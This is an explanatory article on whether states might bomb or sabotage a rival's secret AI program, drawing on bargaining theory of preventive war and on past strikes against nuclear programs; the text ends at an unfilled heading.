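# Military responses to a rival state's suspected secret AI program, and whether threats to use force are believable

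## What is a military response to a suspected secret AI program?

A military response to a suspected secret AI program is one state's use or threat of force to stop or slow another state's hidden work on very powerful artificial intelligence. States have bombed reactors and sabotaged equipment to keep rivals from building nuclear weapons, and strategists now ask whether advanced AI could provoke the same behavior, especially between the United States and China.

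Suppose satellite photographs show a very large new building, with its own power plant, in a remote part of a rival state that has declared no such site. An informant says engineers there are training an AI model far stronger than any the rival has made public. The leaders of the watching state ask their advisers what they can do. The advisers can quickly list the options, but they cannot say with confidence what the building is for, how far the work has progressed, or what the rival would do with the finished model.

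Bombing that building would be a *preventive attack*, which a state makes to stop a rival from growing stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. A *preemptive attack* is one a state makes because it believes its rival is about to strike. Standard examples are Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor for prevention and its 1967 attack on Egypt, which began the Six-Day War, for preemption. Nothing in the scenario suggests that the rival is about to attack anyone, so the case for force rests on a forecast that the rival will grow stronger. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller of the US research organization RAND considers preventive attack the path to war most closely tied to competition over AI. He defines it loosely to include cyberattacks and similar means as well as armed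 force.

The leaders could also threaten force and hope never to use it. *Deterrence* means persuading a state not to start something by making it expect failure or consequences it will not accept. *Compellence* means using threats to make a state stop or undo something it is already doing. In the scenario, training has begun, so a demand to halt it is compellence. Both kinds of threat depend on *credibility*, the degree to which the target believes the other side will carry them out. They also depend on an *assurance*, the promise that the target will be spared if it complies, because a government that expects to be bombed either way has little reason to comply.

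### The technology at issue

The scenario involves fear of AI stronger than today's. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, but definitions differ in how much they require. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, refer to human-level or superhuman cognition. Mueller adds a much stronger condition, that the system must be able to improve itself and create new applications without human help. The definition matters to a government that wants to act before a rival develops AGI. A rival with AGI by the CNAS definition could still need years to turn it into power, whereas a rival with AGI by Mueller's definition would already have the ability that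 leads enthusiasts to expect explosive growth and new weapons soon afterwards.

*Superintelligence* means AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Some strategists think it could give a state a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist that state. A state developing superintelligence would have trouble reassuring its rivals, even if it sincerely meant no harm, because a state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now not to use that strength. Theorists of war call this a *commitment problem*.

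As of autumn 2026, AI systems write software, analyze data and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The United States and China lead in developing them. Russia is far behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026). Expert forecasts have differed by years. In the 2025 volume, Miles Brundage expected AI to manage most economically valuable computer work by 2027, while Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s. Mueller also argued that the risk of war depends less on when AGI actually arrives than on when leaders believe it will, which seems right, since leaders order attacks based on what they expect.

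Governments treat advanced AI as a security matter because it promises both economic and military strength. Mitre and Predd describe policymakers facing the prospect that AI will soon match people in nearly every field of economic or military importance. CNAS notes that the US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Researchers have also begun to study whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival (Burdette and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

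### What an AI program consists of

A *frontier* AI program builds the most capable models of its time. It needs specialized chips, data centers to house them, a lot of electricity, and researchers who know how to run the work. Training, a computation that can last for months, turns data into a model, which is a set of very large files. The program also accumulates the software and techniques that make training succeed. Mueller lists nearly all of these as possible targets, along with chip factories and investors. The effects of an attack would vary considerably among these targets.

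| Part | What an attack can do | Can the owner copy it? | How the owner recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Destroy them | No, each one is a manufactured object | Buys or makes more, slowly if suppliers refuse to sell |
| Data centers | Burn, flood or disable them | No | Repairs or builds anew, over months or years |
| Electricity | Cut generation or transmission | No | Repairs the supply or finds another |
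| Researchers | Kill them, frighten them or lure them away | In part, by training colleagues | Recruits and trains, over years |
| Model files | Delete or corrupt the copies within reach | Yes, quickly and cheaply | Restores a backup, or repeats the training if none survives |
| Methods | Very little | Yes, through staff, publications and theft | Seldom has to |

Over eleven days in Russia in October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to the technology company Yandex, one belonging to the bank Sberbank and one serving the social network VKontakte, according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the damaged sites held roughly 11% of the country's data center capacity. About a month later, Yandex had restored access to some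 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and had permanently lost the other 3%. A Russian newspaper estimated that fully repairing the buildings and equipment would take up to six months, and most of the experts in Fortune's report expected months, if not years.

Chips may be the slowest part to replace. Yandex's supercomputers ran on Nvidia A100 processors, an American design that sanctions make hard for Russia to buy, so the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set Russian AI back. That judgment assumes the drones wrecked the machines, which neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said when Reuters reported on the attacks in *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* (KSL, 2026). The figures for lost data come from ordinary cloud customers, and a developer would presumably guard its best model's files more carefully and keep copies in several places.

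Strategists call a facility or input a *chokepoint* if losing it would halt or long delay a whole program. The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers, which made them nearly a chokepoint for Yandex but not for Russia, since Sberbank had two supercomputers of its own, the better one in Moscow. To cause more than a few months' delay, an attacker has to find a true chokepoint or hit many sites at once. A country that makes its own advanced chips would recover faster than Russia can.

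### Three ways to keep a program secret

A *covert program* is a weapons or technology effort whose existence, purpose or progress a state hides. An attacker makes different mistakes depending on which of these the state hides.

The building in the scenario is a hidden site that its owner never announced and the watching state found by luck or persistence. The Council on Foreign Relations considers data centers hard to conceal. They have averaged around 100,000 square feet, those for frontier AI can be much larger, and most stand above ground. Some concealment is still possible. After the October strikes, some Russian lawmakers wanted data centers moved underground to protect them from drones, which would also make them harder to see. A state that has found one hidden site cannot be sure there are no others.

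A site can also be in plain view while its purpose stays hidden. A data center's owner may truthfully say that it runs shopping sites and hospital records, while it also trains a military model. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, contrast this with nuclear technology, which has observable infrastructure in a narrow niche. Civilian and military AI are deeply mixed and often work the same way. An attacker who is wrong about a site's purpose destroys civilian services, and one who is right may well destroy them too. Two of the Yandex sites served both everyday cloud customers and AI, and the strikes disrupted banking, ride-hailing and navigation across Russia and reportedly made arbitration courts postpone hearings.

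Hidden progress is the hardest of the three to uncover, because the site and its purpose may both be public. A company can announce that it is training a new model and keep the results to itself. Mueller expects outsiders to have difficulty monitoring the pace of work toward AGI precisely, and CNAS allows that AGI might emerge without a clear or observable moment of arrival. Even progress already made is hard to measure. Sberbank estimated that leading Russian models were up to nine months behind the American and Chinese ones, while a Kremlin-aligned university put Russia's lag at as much as three to five years. The two estimates may cover different things, but a foreign government trying to time an attack would face the same range of uncertainty. It could strike too early and start a war over an ordinary model, or strike too late, when copies of a dangerous one were already in several cities.

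Sarah Kreps, in the opening essay of the same volume, argues that this long period of not knowing is more dangerous than the arrival of AGI. Brundage disagrees and sees the speed of the race as the danger, since it rewards developers who cut corners on safety. Both worries apply to the leaders in the scenario. They have found the building, but two of the three kinds of secrecy remain.

### The range of responses

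Diplomacy, export controls and espionage are not military responses, although armed services often do some of the spying. Diplomacy is the mildest. The watching state can ask what the building is, protest, propose inspections, or offer something in return for a halt. Export controls come next. They deny the rival chips, or the machines and software needed to make and use them, and they can work. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in September 2026 that trouble buying modern processors was the biggest reason for Russia's lag. Spies can learn how far the program has got and can also steal its results. Mueller thinks China might prefer to follow close behind American developers and collect their research through espionage, in which case attacking them would be self-defeating.

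Covert sabotage damages equipment or spoils work while hiding who did it. A cyberattack does similar harm through computer networks. An intelligence agency can carry out either one without a soldier crossing a border, which blurs the line between military and non-military action. Under Mueller's broad definition, both count as preventive attack because they harm the rival's program by means outside normal peaceful competition. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, involves the same kinds of action. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes these as ranging from covert operations against training runs to physical damage.

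Limited strikes are military by any definition. Aircraft, missiles or drones hit a few chosen sites, and the attacker hopes the conflict ends there. War is the last step, and whether it happens also depends on how the target responds. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026), the CNAS report also moves from cyber sabotage, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation," to "kinetic attacks" with bombs and missiles, the final and most dangerous option. The report's formal recommendation is for an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, although TechRadar's headline makes it sound like a call to bomb China.

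Mueller looks at two features of any attack, how extreme it is and how readily the victim can tell who did it, because a single scale from mild to severe leaves some things out. Assassinating a few researchers, for example, destroys no buildings, yet it might outrage the target more than a fire in an empty data hall. A state cannot easily threaten retaliation for a cyberattack or an accident at a power station if it may never be able to show who caused it. Attacks that are hard to trace are therefore the least likely to start a war and the hardest to deter by threat.

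### The record so far

No government has acknowledged attacking another country to stop it from developing AI, and no public evidence establishes that as the motive for any known attack. States have struck places where AI work is done, and in two cases people have alleged that the AI work was the reason.

The first is the strike of April 6, 2026 on Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, during the US and Israeli war against Iran. It damaged a center that had spent two years training Persian-language models. The university's president believes the attackers wanted to keep Iran from acquiring AI, according to Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026). Israel said it attacked Iranian universities because they contained military infrastructure, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The two accounts can overlap,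 since reports collected in Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) suggested that the target may have been AI computing linked to defense research. The data center also supported thousands of other digital services, according to Anews' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026). By the Iranian science minister's count, the war had damaged at least 30 universities, and such a broad campaign is weak evidence of a specific aim against AI.

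The second case is Ukraine's campaign against Russian data centers. A Reuters report carried by KSL described the strikes as "appearing to target" Russia's AI ambitions. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the first Yandex strike was a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters, according to Babel's *Zelensky on the attack on the data center in Russia* (2026). The timing supports his explanation, since Russia had begun its wave of such attacks in late September. Iran justified a July strike on an Amazon data center in the Gulf by citing the company's services to US military intelligence, Egypt Independent reported.

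All of these attacks took place in wars that had begun for other reasons, so no leader had to decide whether a rival's AI was worth starting a war over. The Iranian and Russian sites were also not secret. The center at Sharif served hundreds of Iranian companies, and Yandex's best supercomputer ranked 101st on a published list of the world's most powerful machines.

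## Why would a state attack now instead of waiting?

Political scientists have long studied the choice between attacking a rising rival now and waiting. They start from the fact that war is wasteful. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why two governments that both know this would still fight, when they could agree beforehand on roughly the same outcome and avoid the losses.

He illustrates the puzzle with two players dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less the $20), so any split that gives both more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. These splits make up the *bargaining range*. A lopsided balance of power shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If one player would win nine times in ten, war is worth $70 to that player and a loss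 of $10 to the other, so any split that gives the stronger player more than $70 is still better for both than fighting.

A government's wish to be rid of a rival's AI program therefore cannot by itself explain an attack. The rival would also lose from a war, so it could offer to slow the program, admit inspectors or give up something else in return for keeping it. Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why such a deal might fail. The first is private information: each government knows more than the other about its own strength and willingness to fight, and each has reason to exaggerate them. If both players in the example were certain of winning, each would hold out for $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. The second is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good deal but one of them would break it later.

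A secret AI program could make states disagree about what is being built and also make one of them fear the result. These problems need different remedies. Inspections and better intelligence can settle the disagreement, but they do little to reassure a government that knows exactly what its rival is building and expects to be harmed by it.

### A promise the stronger rival would not keep

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, and each values next year's prize at 90% of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9). The whole stream of prizes is then worth 10 today. One state is in decline. It would win a war now with probability 0.6, but its rival will complete a new technology within the year that lowers this probability to 0.3. The winner of a war keeps the prize for good.

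If a war would inflict losses of c on the declining state, attacking now is worth 6 − c to it. It has to compare this with the most its rival can credibly offer for peace. This year the rival can hand over the entire prize, worth 1. From next year, the rival will be stronger and will need to offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 3 − c. If c is more than 3, the declining state would rather give in than fight, so it gets nothing. The best credible offer is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 3 − c).

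If war costs 2, the declining state gets 4 by attacking and 1.9 by accepting the offer. If war costs 4, it gets 2 by attacking and 1 by accepting. Attacking pays whenever c is below 5, which is half the value of the entire prize. (Fearon's own formula would put the limit at 23, but it assumes that the rival's later demand stays below the whole prize, and here that fails once c reaches 3.)

Without the shift in power, the two states could avoid war as long as fighting would cause each of them some loss, however small. The declining state could take 0.6 of the prize every year, worth 6 in total, and its rival could take the remaining 0.4, worth 4. Both would do better than by fighting, because neither would suffer the losses of war.

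The rival in the example would promise a generous share of future prizes to avoid an attack while it is weak. But once it is strong, it gains by breaking the promise, and no court or world government can enforce it. Fearon points out that the declining state cannot bind itself either. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, its rival would gain no leverage from the new technology, and an attack today would be unnecessary. But when a war costs 4, fighting next year would be worth −1 to the declining state, so the rival has no reason to believe the threat.

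The declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect its rival to invade. Fearon writes that it attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled much of the Gulf's oil could have set terms for a country that relied on that oil. A government could reason the same way about AI if it expected a rival with superintelligence to dictate terms on trade or territory.

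The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition: bargaining breaks down when power shifts within a single period by more than the losses the two sides avoid by not fighting. Suppose the declining state's chances still fall from 0.6 to 0.3, but in six yearly steps of 0.05. The rival can then compensate it for each year's small loss out of that year's prize, and an attack is worthwhile only if the losses from fighting are below 0.5, a tenth of the earlier limit. A series of such deals would be possible if AI gave the rival a slowly growing edge over a decade, but might not be if the AI quickly improved itself.

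In these models, war can happen even if the rival isn't greedy. In Powell's version, the declining state makes all the offers and so keeps everything that peace saves, but it still attacks if the shift in power is large compared with the damage from war. For very patient states and the same drop of 0.3, it attacks if war would destroy less than about 23% of the prize. Powell also describes a reason to fight even without a shift in power. Deterring a rival indefinitely means paying for armed forces indefinitely, so a state may prefer one war if it expects that to be cheaper. An expensive AI race could give a government the same reason to attack, if it believed that war would end the race.

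### Could the rising state make itself safe to live with?

Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. European powers once did something similar when they let their neighbors make compensating gains. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, doubt that this would work for the most important new weapons, because a transfer large enough to offset them would endanger the state that made it. AI might be easier to share than territory, since the owner can easily copy a finished model and could in principle give the rival a copy. The rival would still need the chips to run it and would have to trust that the owner had not kept something better.

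In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the commitment problem to an American lead in AI, with countries such as China as the potential attackers. They doubt that AI will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, but argue that the fear of one could be enough to provoke preventive action. The United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival, but the gains from breaking that promise might far exceed any penalty it could agree to beforehand. American intentions might also change if new people took office or if the same people found that domination was within reach.

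Patell and Guest are more hopeful once they account for a rival government's uncertainty. That government may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to destroy other states. If the government gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, it puts the chance of all three at one in eight. The United States would then only need to keep that estimate below the level at which war looks worthwhile. Rivals who expected to catch up within a few years would need reassurance only until then.

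### When the build-up is secret

A government chooses whether to build a secret AI program, and it can weigh the risk of being attacked when it decides. Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war leave out this choice and treat the shift in power as something that happens on its own, like economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make. In their model, if the watching state can see every investment, the result is peace, because its rival has no reason to pay for a program that would bring on an attack before it was finished. If the watching state might miss the program, its rival may be tempted to complete it in secret and reveal it when it is too late to stop. The watching state knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, and the suspected program may turn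 out not to exist, as happened in Iraq in 2003.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program costs the rival 1 to build and would move benefits worth 4 from the watching state to the rival. An attack would cost the watching state 2 and would certainly stop the program, so the watching state attacks any program it detects. It also has to decide what to do when it has detected nothing. If it never attacked on suspicion, the rival might build, but if the rival always built, the watching state would always attack. Neither can settle on a predictable policy, so each chooses at random, and the formulas in Debs and Monteiro's appendix give the probabilities.

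| Chance of detecting a program | Rival builds | Watching state attacks | Share of attacks that find no program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| Above 75% | 0% | 0% | None |

Real governments would not attack this often, but the direction of the changes is informative. Better detection makes war less likely, a result that Debs and Monteiro prove in general. At first it also makes the rival build more often, because a state with good sensors is more reassured when they find nothing and attacks less on suspicion. Once the chance of detection exceeds 75%, the rival has less than a one-in-four chance of gaining 4, which is not worth the cost of 1, so it stops building and there is no war. A moderate improvement in intelligence about a rival's data centers could therefore prevent some mistaken attacks without deterring the rival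 from building.

When a program takes years, the watching state can wait and look again instead of attacking now. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that is trying to build nuclear weapons while another state imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. Unless the two reach a deal, the observer waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. The outcome depends largely on chance. The program may advance faster than the observer expects and succeed before the observer can stop it. The observer may learn of a breakthrough in time to strike, or come close to war and then discover that the program has stalled. It may also attack because it wrongly believes the program is nearly complete. Bas and Coe find that intelligence estimates and the actual progress of programs explain most of the historical encounters between states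 seeking the bomb and states that considered attacking them.

A state can grow more alarmed the longer it waits without news. Suppose a rival's program has a 30% chance each year of clearing its first technical hurdle and, from that same year on, a 10% chance each year of clearing the second and final one. After a year of hearing nothing and seeing no finished weapon, the watching state should estimate a 28% chance that the rival has cleared the first hurdle. With continued silence, that estimate should rise to 47% after two years and 77% after five. If the state would attack a program it knew to be at that stage, it may eventually attack on the estimate alone.

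In Bas and Coe's nuclear model, the danger of preventive war ends once the rival has the weapon. The other state then makes larger concessions instead of fighting. This works partly because a test explosion reveals that the program has succeeded. AI has no agreed equivalent, so years of silence could mean that the rival has failed, is close to succeeding, or already has the AI that the other state hoped to prevent. In the last case, a strike would start a war too late to stop the rival from getting it.

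The two sides might also reach a deal to stop the program. In later work, Bas and Coe conclude that such deals are possible only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow. A deal is most likely early, when the program is rudimentary, or late, when the other state believes the program is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, even though it is backed by the threat of immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one and keep building. If AI programs worked the same way, proposals to stop them might fail for years and then succeed only under the threat of war.

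### Should a government act on suspicion?

These models describe how two governments respond to each other. An adviser deciding whether to recommend a strike on one suspicious building can use a simpler test. Let r be the chance that the dangerous program exists, s the chance that a strike would stop it, L the loss that stopping it would avoid, and C the loss that striking would cause. The strike is worthwhile if r × s × L is greater than C. If r is 0.5, s is 0.4 and L is 10, C has to be less than 2.

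A loss of 10 equals the value of the entire prize in the earlier example, so the doubts about r and s have reduced the acceptable cost by four fifths. C has to include retaliation, the risk of a wider war and the damage done if the building turns out to be harmless. Leaders who want to attack can justify almost any cost by raising L. If a government believes its survival is at stake and sets L at 1,000, it can justify a cost of almost 1 even if it sees only a 1% chance that the program exists and a 10% chance of stopping it. Against a nuclear-armed rival, though, a wider war could also threaten the government's survival, which raises C too.

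The test compares striking with doing nothing, but a government can often wait for better evidence. Suppose a strike has a downside of 1, so on the figures above, striking now is worth 2 − 1 = 1. Suppose also that by waiting, the government will learn for certain whether the program exists, and can then strike only if it does. If a later strike is just as likely to succeed, waiting is worth 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5. Waiting is better as long as the later strike's chance of success stays above 0.3. A government may expect that chance to fall below 0.3 if it thinks its rival will finish, disperse its equipment or copy its model files within weeks, and this is the strongest reason for acting on incomplete evidence.

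Better evidence about a rival can make a government more willing to fight. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims and made a series of concessions. After he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, they grew increasingly confident that they could not satisfy him and became readier to fight. An inspection that confirmed a rival's secret AI program could likewise make an attack more likely.

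A strike may also only delay the program, which makes L much smaller. If stopping a program for good avoids a loss of 1 a year, worth 10 in total, then postponing it by two years avoids a loss of only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. With r and s unchanged, the strike would have to cost less than 0.38. Ukraine struck Russian data centers in October 2026, and most of the experts in Fortune's report expected repairs to take months, if not years. A strike on data centers alone may therefore only delay an AI program.

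Fearon's and Powell's models assume that war settles the matter permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting would remove the commitment problem unless it destroyed one of the states. A damaged rival that can rebuild will pose the same threat again. Bas and Coe (2012) acknowledge that a limited attack might need repeating, although each one would presumably do less damage than a full war. An attacker could also use the time it gained to pull ahead or to negotiate. Either argument can justify a strike that only buys time, but the attacker then has to take the later strikes into account or have a believable plan for the extra months.

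### How well does the theory predict war?

Fearon's and Powell's models assume that states can foresee the shift in power, but real governments have to guess. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models those guesses and concludes that the standard models predict too many wars because they leave out this uncertainty. Commitment problems still cause war in its model, but uncertainty weakens their effect.

Doubt about whether the rival's technology will work weakens the case for attacking now, but moderate doubt does not weaken it much. In the earlier example, the declining state's chance of winning was about to fall from 0.6 to 0.3. If the technology has only an even chance of working, with no further shift in power if it fails, the largest losses from war at which attacking is still worthwhile fall from 5 to about 4.2. If it has a one-in-ten chance, attacking is not worthwhile however small the losses.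 Leaders who think superintelligence is a remote possibility should therefore prefer to wait, while those who think it as likely as not should behave almost as if it were certain.

Bas and Coe's 2012 model also treats the shift in power as uncertain. They find that war is more likely when leaders expect the shift to be large, likely and lasting, whether or not it then happens. A state may therefore attack a program that would have failed, or leave alone one that succeeds. President Harry Truman knew that the Soviet Union was trying to copy the American atomic bomb and did not attack. Bas and Coe attribute this partly to an American belief that the Soviets would need a long time, which proved wrong in 1949. Some historians emphasize that the United States was unprepared for war or had moral objections to starting one. The episode is weak evidence of how the United States would have acted if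 it had expected a Soviet bomb within months.

Scholars also disagree about how much preventive motives matter. The historian A.J.P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, while the political scientist Jack Levy argues that such motives are rarely enough on their own to cause war. Fearon's view is closer to Levy's. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing military power and accepted a serious risk of war, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would tolerate Austria's demands on Serbia. In Fearon's reading, their fear of Russia made them more willing to take that risk in a crisis that had other causes.

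Fear of a rival's AI could work the same way. In peacetime, attacking a data center means starting a war. If two states are already close to war, for instance over Taiwan, much of the war's damage may look unavoidable, and a strike on the rival's AI program may seem to add little to it. A suspicion too weak to justify an attack in peacetime could then be enough to justify one.

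## Which secret nuclear programs were attacked, and which were left alone?

Most attacks on nuclear programs have come during wars that were already under way. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, found only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel: on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007. They also looked for attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. The table lists the main cases, both carried out and only considered. Those up to 2007 come from Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted the nuclear sites or materials of countries without nuclear weapons.

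| Date | Attacker or would-be attacker | Target | War already under way? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | Yes | Struck |
| 1963–64 | United States | China's nuclear sites | No | Spared |
| 1967 | Egypt | Dimona, Israel | No, but one was days away | Spared |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | Y Plant, South Africa | No | Spared |
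| 1980 | Iran | Osirak, Iraq | Yes | Struck |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak, Iraq | No | Struck |
| 1982–87 | India | Kahuta, Pakistan | No | Spared |
| From 1984 | Iraq | Bushehr, Iran | Yes | Struck |
| 1991 | United States | Tuwaitha and other sites, Iraq | Yes | Struck |
| 1993 | United States | Zaafaraniyah, Iraq | Not a full-scale one | Struck |
| 1994 | United States | Yongbyon, North Korea | No | Spared |
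| 1998 | United States and Britain | A plant with machine tools for centrifuges, Iraq | Not a full-scale one | Struck |
| 2007 | Israel | Al-Kibar, Syria | No | Struck |
| 2025–26 | Israel and the United States | Enrichment plants and other sites, Iran | Not when Israel first struck in June 2025 | Struck |

The count of two peacetime strikes depends on how one classifies the attacks on Iraq in the 1990s. The United States fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant in 1993 to punish Iraq for obstructing nuclear inspections, and the 1998 bombing followed a similar dispute. Fuhrmann and Kreps presumably regard both as part of the conflict that began with the 1991 Gulf War. Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025, after their count, adds a third case.

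Few of the targets were completely secret. France supplied Osirak for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had it under safeguards. West Germany was helping Iran build Bushehr as an ordinary power station. The attackers knew where these reactors were, and any doubt was about their purpose. Such doubts are hard to settle because a reactor that produces electricity or medical isotopes can also produce plutonium for bombs. India carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 with the help of a civilian research reactor from Canada.

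Syria, by contrast, hid the al-Kibar site itself. Iraq also had hidden sites in 1991, and some escaped American bombing because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were. Some programs have therefore gone untouched only because nobody found them.

### Which states attack, and which do they attack?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They counted a state as having seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet-level official authorized a strike that never took place, if its government asked another to help it attack a third, or if senior officials argued for a strike in private. Their statistical analysis compares pairs of states, one with a nuclear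 program and one that might attack it, to identify what distinguishes the pairs in which the second state attacked or seriously considered attacking.

They found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or seriously consider it, if they had fought the other state before, if that state was highly autocratic, and if the two states' foreign-policy interests diverged. They argue that past fighting makes a government fear that its rival will use the bomb to settle the old dispute. Autocrats worry other governments because legislatures, courts and voters do little to restrain them.

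The estimated effect of past violent conflict is 2.845 (standard error 1.006) on the statistical model's scale, which is not a probability and does not mean that past conflict makes an attack 2.8 times as likely. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), but its size is uncertain, since the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. Fox, Loomas and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction (with author data & code): Fuhrmann & Kreps*, reran the original code on the original data and got the same estimate. This rules out an error in the reported calculation, but classifying the cases differently could still change the result.

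Perceived threat may help explain why Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor but left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, although Algeria may have wanted the bomb too and was among the last countries to consider normal relations with Israel. Fuhrmann points out that Israel had fought Iraq in 1948 and 1973 but had never fought a major war with Algeria. Safeguards didn't change Israel's view of Osirak, because a government tends to assume the worst about what a rival it has fought is building. An inspection agreement for AI data centers could run into the same distrust.

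The evidence on autocracy is harder to interpret. Every strike on a country without nuclear weapons has hit a non-democracy, even though Australia, Britain, France and India all considered building the bomb or built it. But Australia, Britain and France were American allies, and the United States would have been very unlikely to bomb them even if they had been autocracies. Egypt also planned to destroy Israel's main nuclear site, and Pakistan considered attacking India's, although Israel and India were democracies.

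### Five attacks that did not happen

**The United States and China, 1963–64.** President John F. Kennedy seriously considered using force because he feared a Chinese bomb. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs into mainland China. Lyndon Johnson received the plans Kennedy had ordered after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, but chose not to attack, even when a Chinese test was imminent. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. Fuhrmann attributes the restraint partly to the expected military costs. Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, raises the possibility that Johnson looked at the options and concluded it was too late to stop China.

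**Egypt and Dimona, 1967.** Egypt planned to destroy Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, possibly with Soviet help, during the crisis that led to the Six-Day War. It called off an air attack planned for late May after the United States and the Soviet Union warned it not to strike first. On June 5 Israel attacked and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, which ended any prospect of a raid.

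**The Soviet Union and South Africa, 1970s.** When the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test, it asked the United States to help attack the Y Plant, one of South Africa's key nuclear installations. The United States was unwilling, and the Soviet Union did not attack alone. In 1977 Western governments put pressure on South Africa, which abandoned its test site. It then secretly built six nuclear weapons, which it later dismantled voluntarily.

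**India and Kahuta, 1982–87.** Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sought to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982 and again in 1984, in a joint operation with Israel, and her son Rajiv took up the idea in 1986–87. She approved a strike, but India called it off at the last minute, partly for fear that "the international community would condemn us." Pakistan was considering attacks on India's nuclear installations in 1984, and Fuhrmann thinks a raid on Kahuta could well have led to war.

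**The United States and North Korea, 1994.** After IAEA inspectors found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants, the agency sought special inspections. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. William Perry, then the US defense secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues were "prepared to risk a war" to stop the program, though they believed it would be extremely destructive. An American operation would probably also have needed South Korea's cooperation. Former President Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang in June reopened talks. Under the Agreed Framework that followed, North Korea stayed in the treaty and froze its plutonium program in return for power reactors. The agreement later collapsed.

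Three of these cases, China, Pakistan and North Korea, met all the conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps associate with attack. The United States had fought China and North Korea in the Korean War, and India had fought three wars with Pakistan. All three targets were autocracies whose foreign-policy aims were very different from those of the state that considered attacking them. These conditions therefore seem better at predicting which programs will alarm a rival enough to plan an attack than which ones it will bomb.

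Several would-be attackers also failed to find a partner. Besides the American refusal over South Africa, Iran turned down an Israeli proposal in 1977 for joint strikes on Iraq, and President George W. Bush declined Israel's request in 2007 to bomb al-Kibar. Israel later destroyed the Iraqi reactor and al-Kibar by itself, but the Soviet Union dropped the idea of attacking South Africa's program.

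### Does the fear of retaliation hold attackers back?

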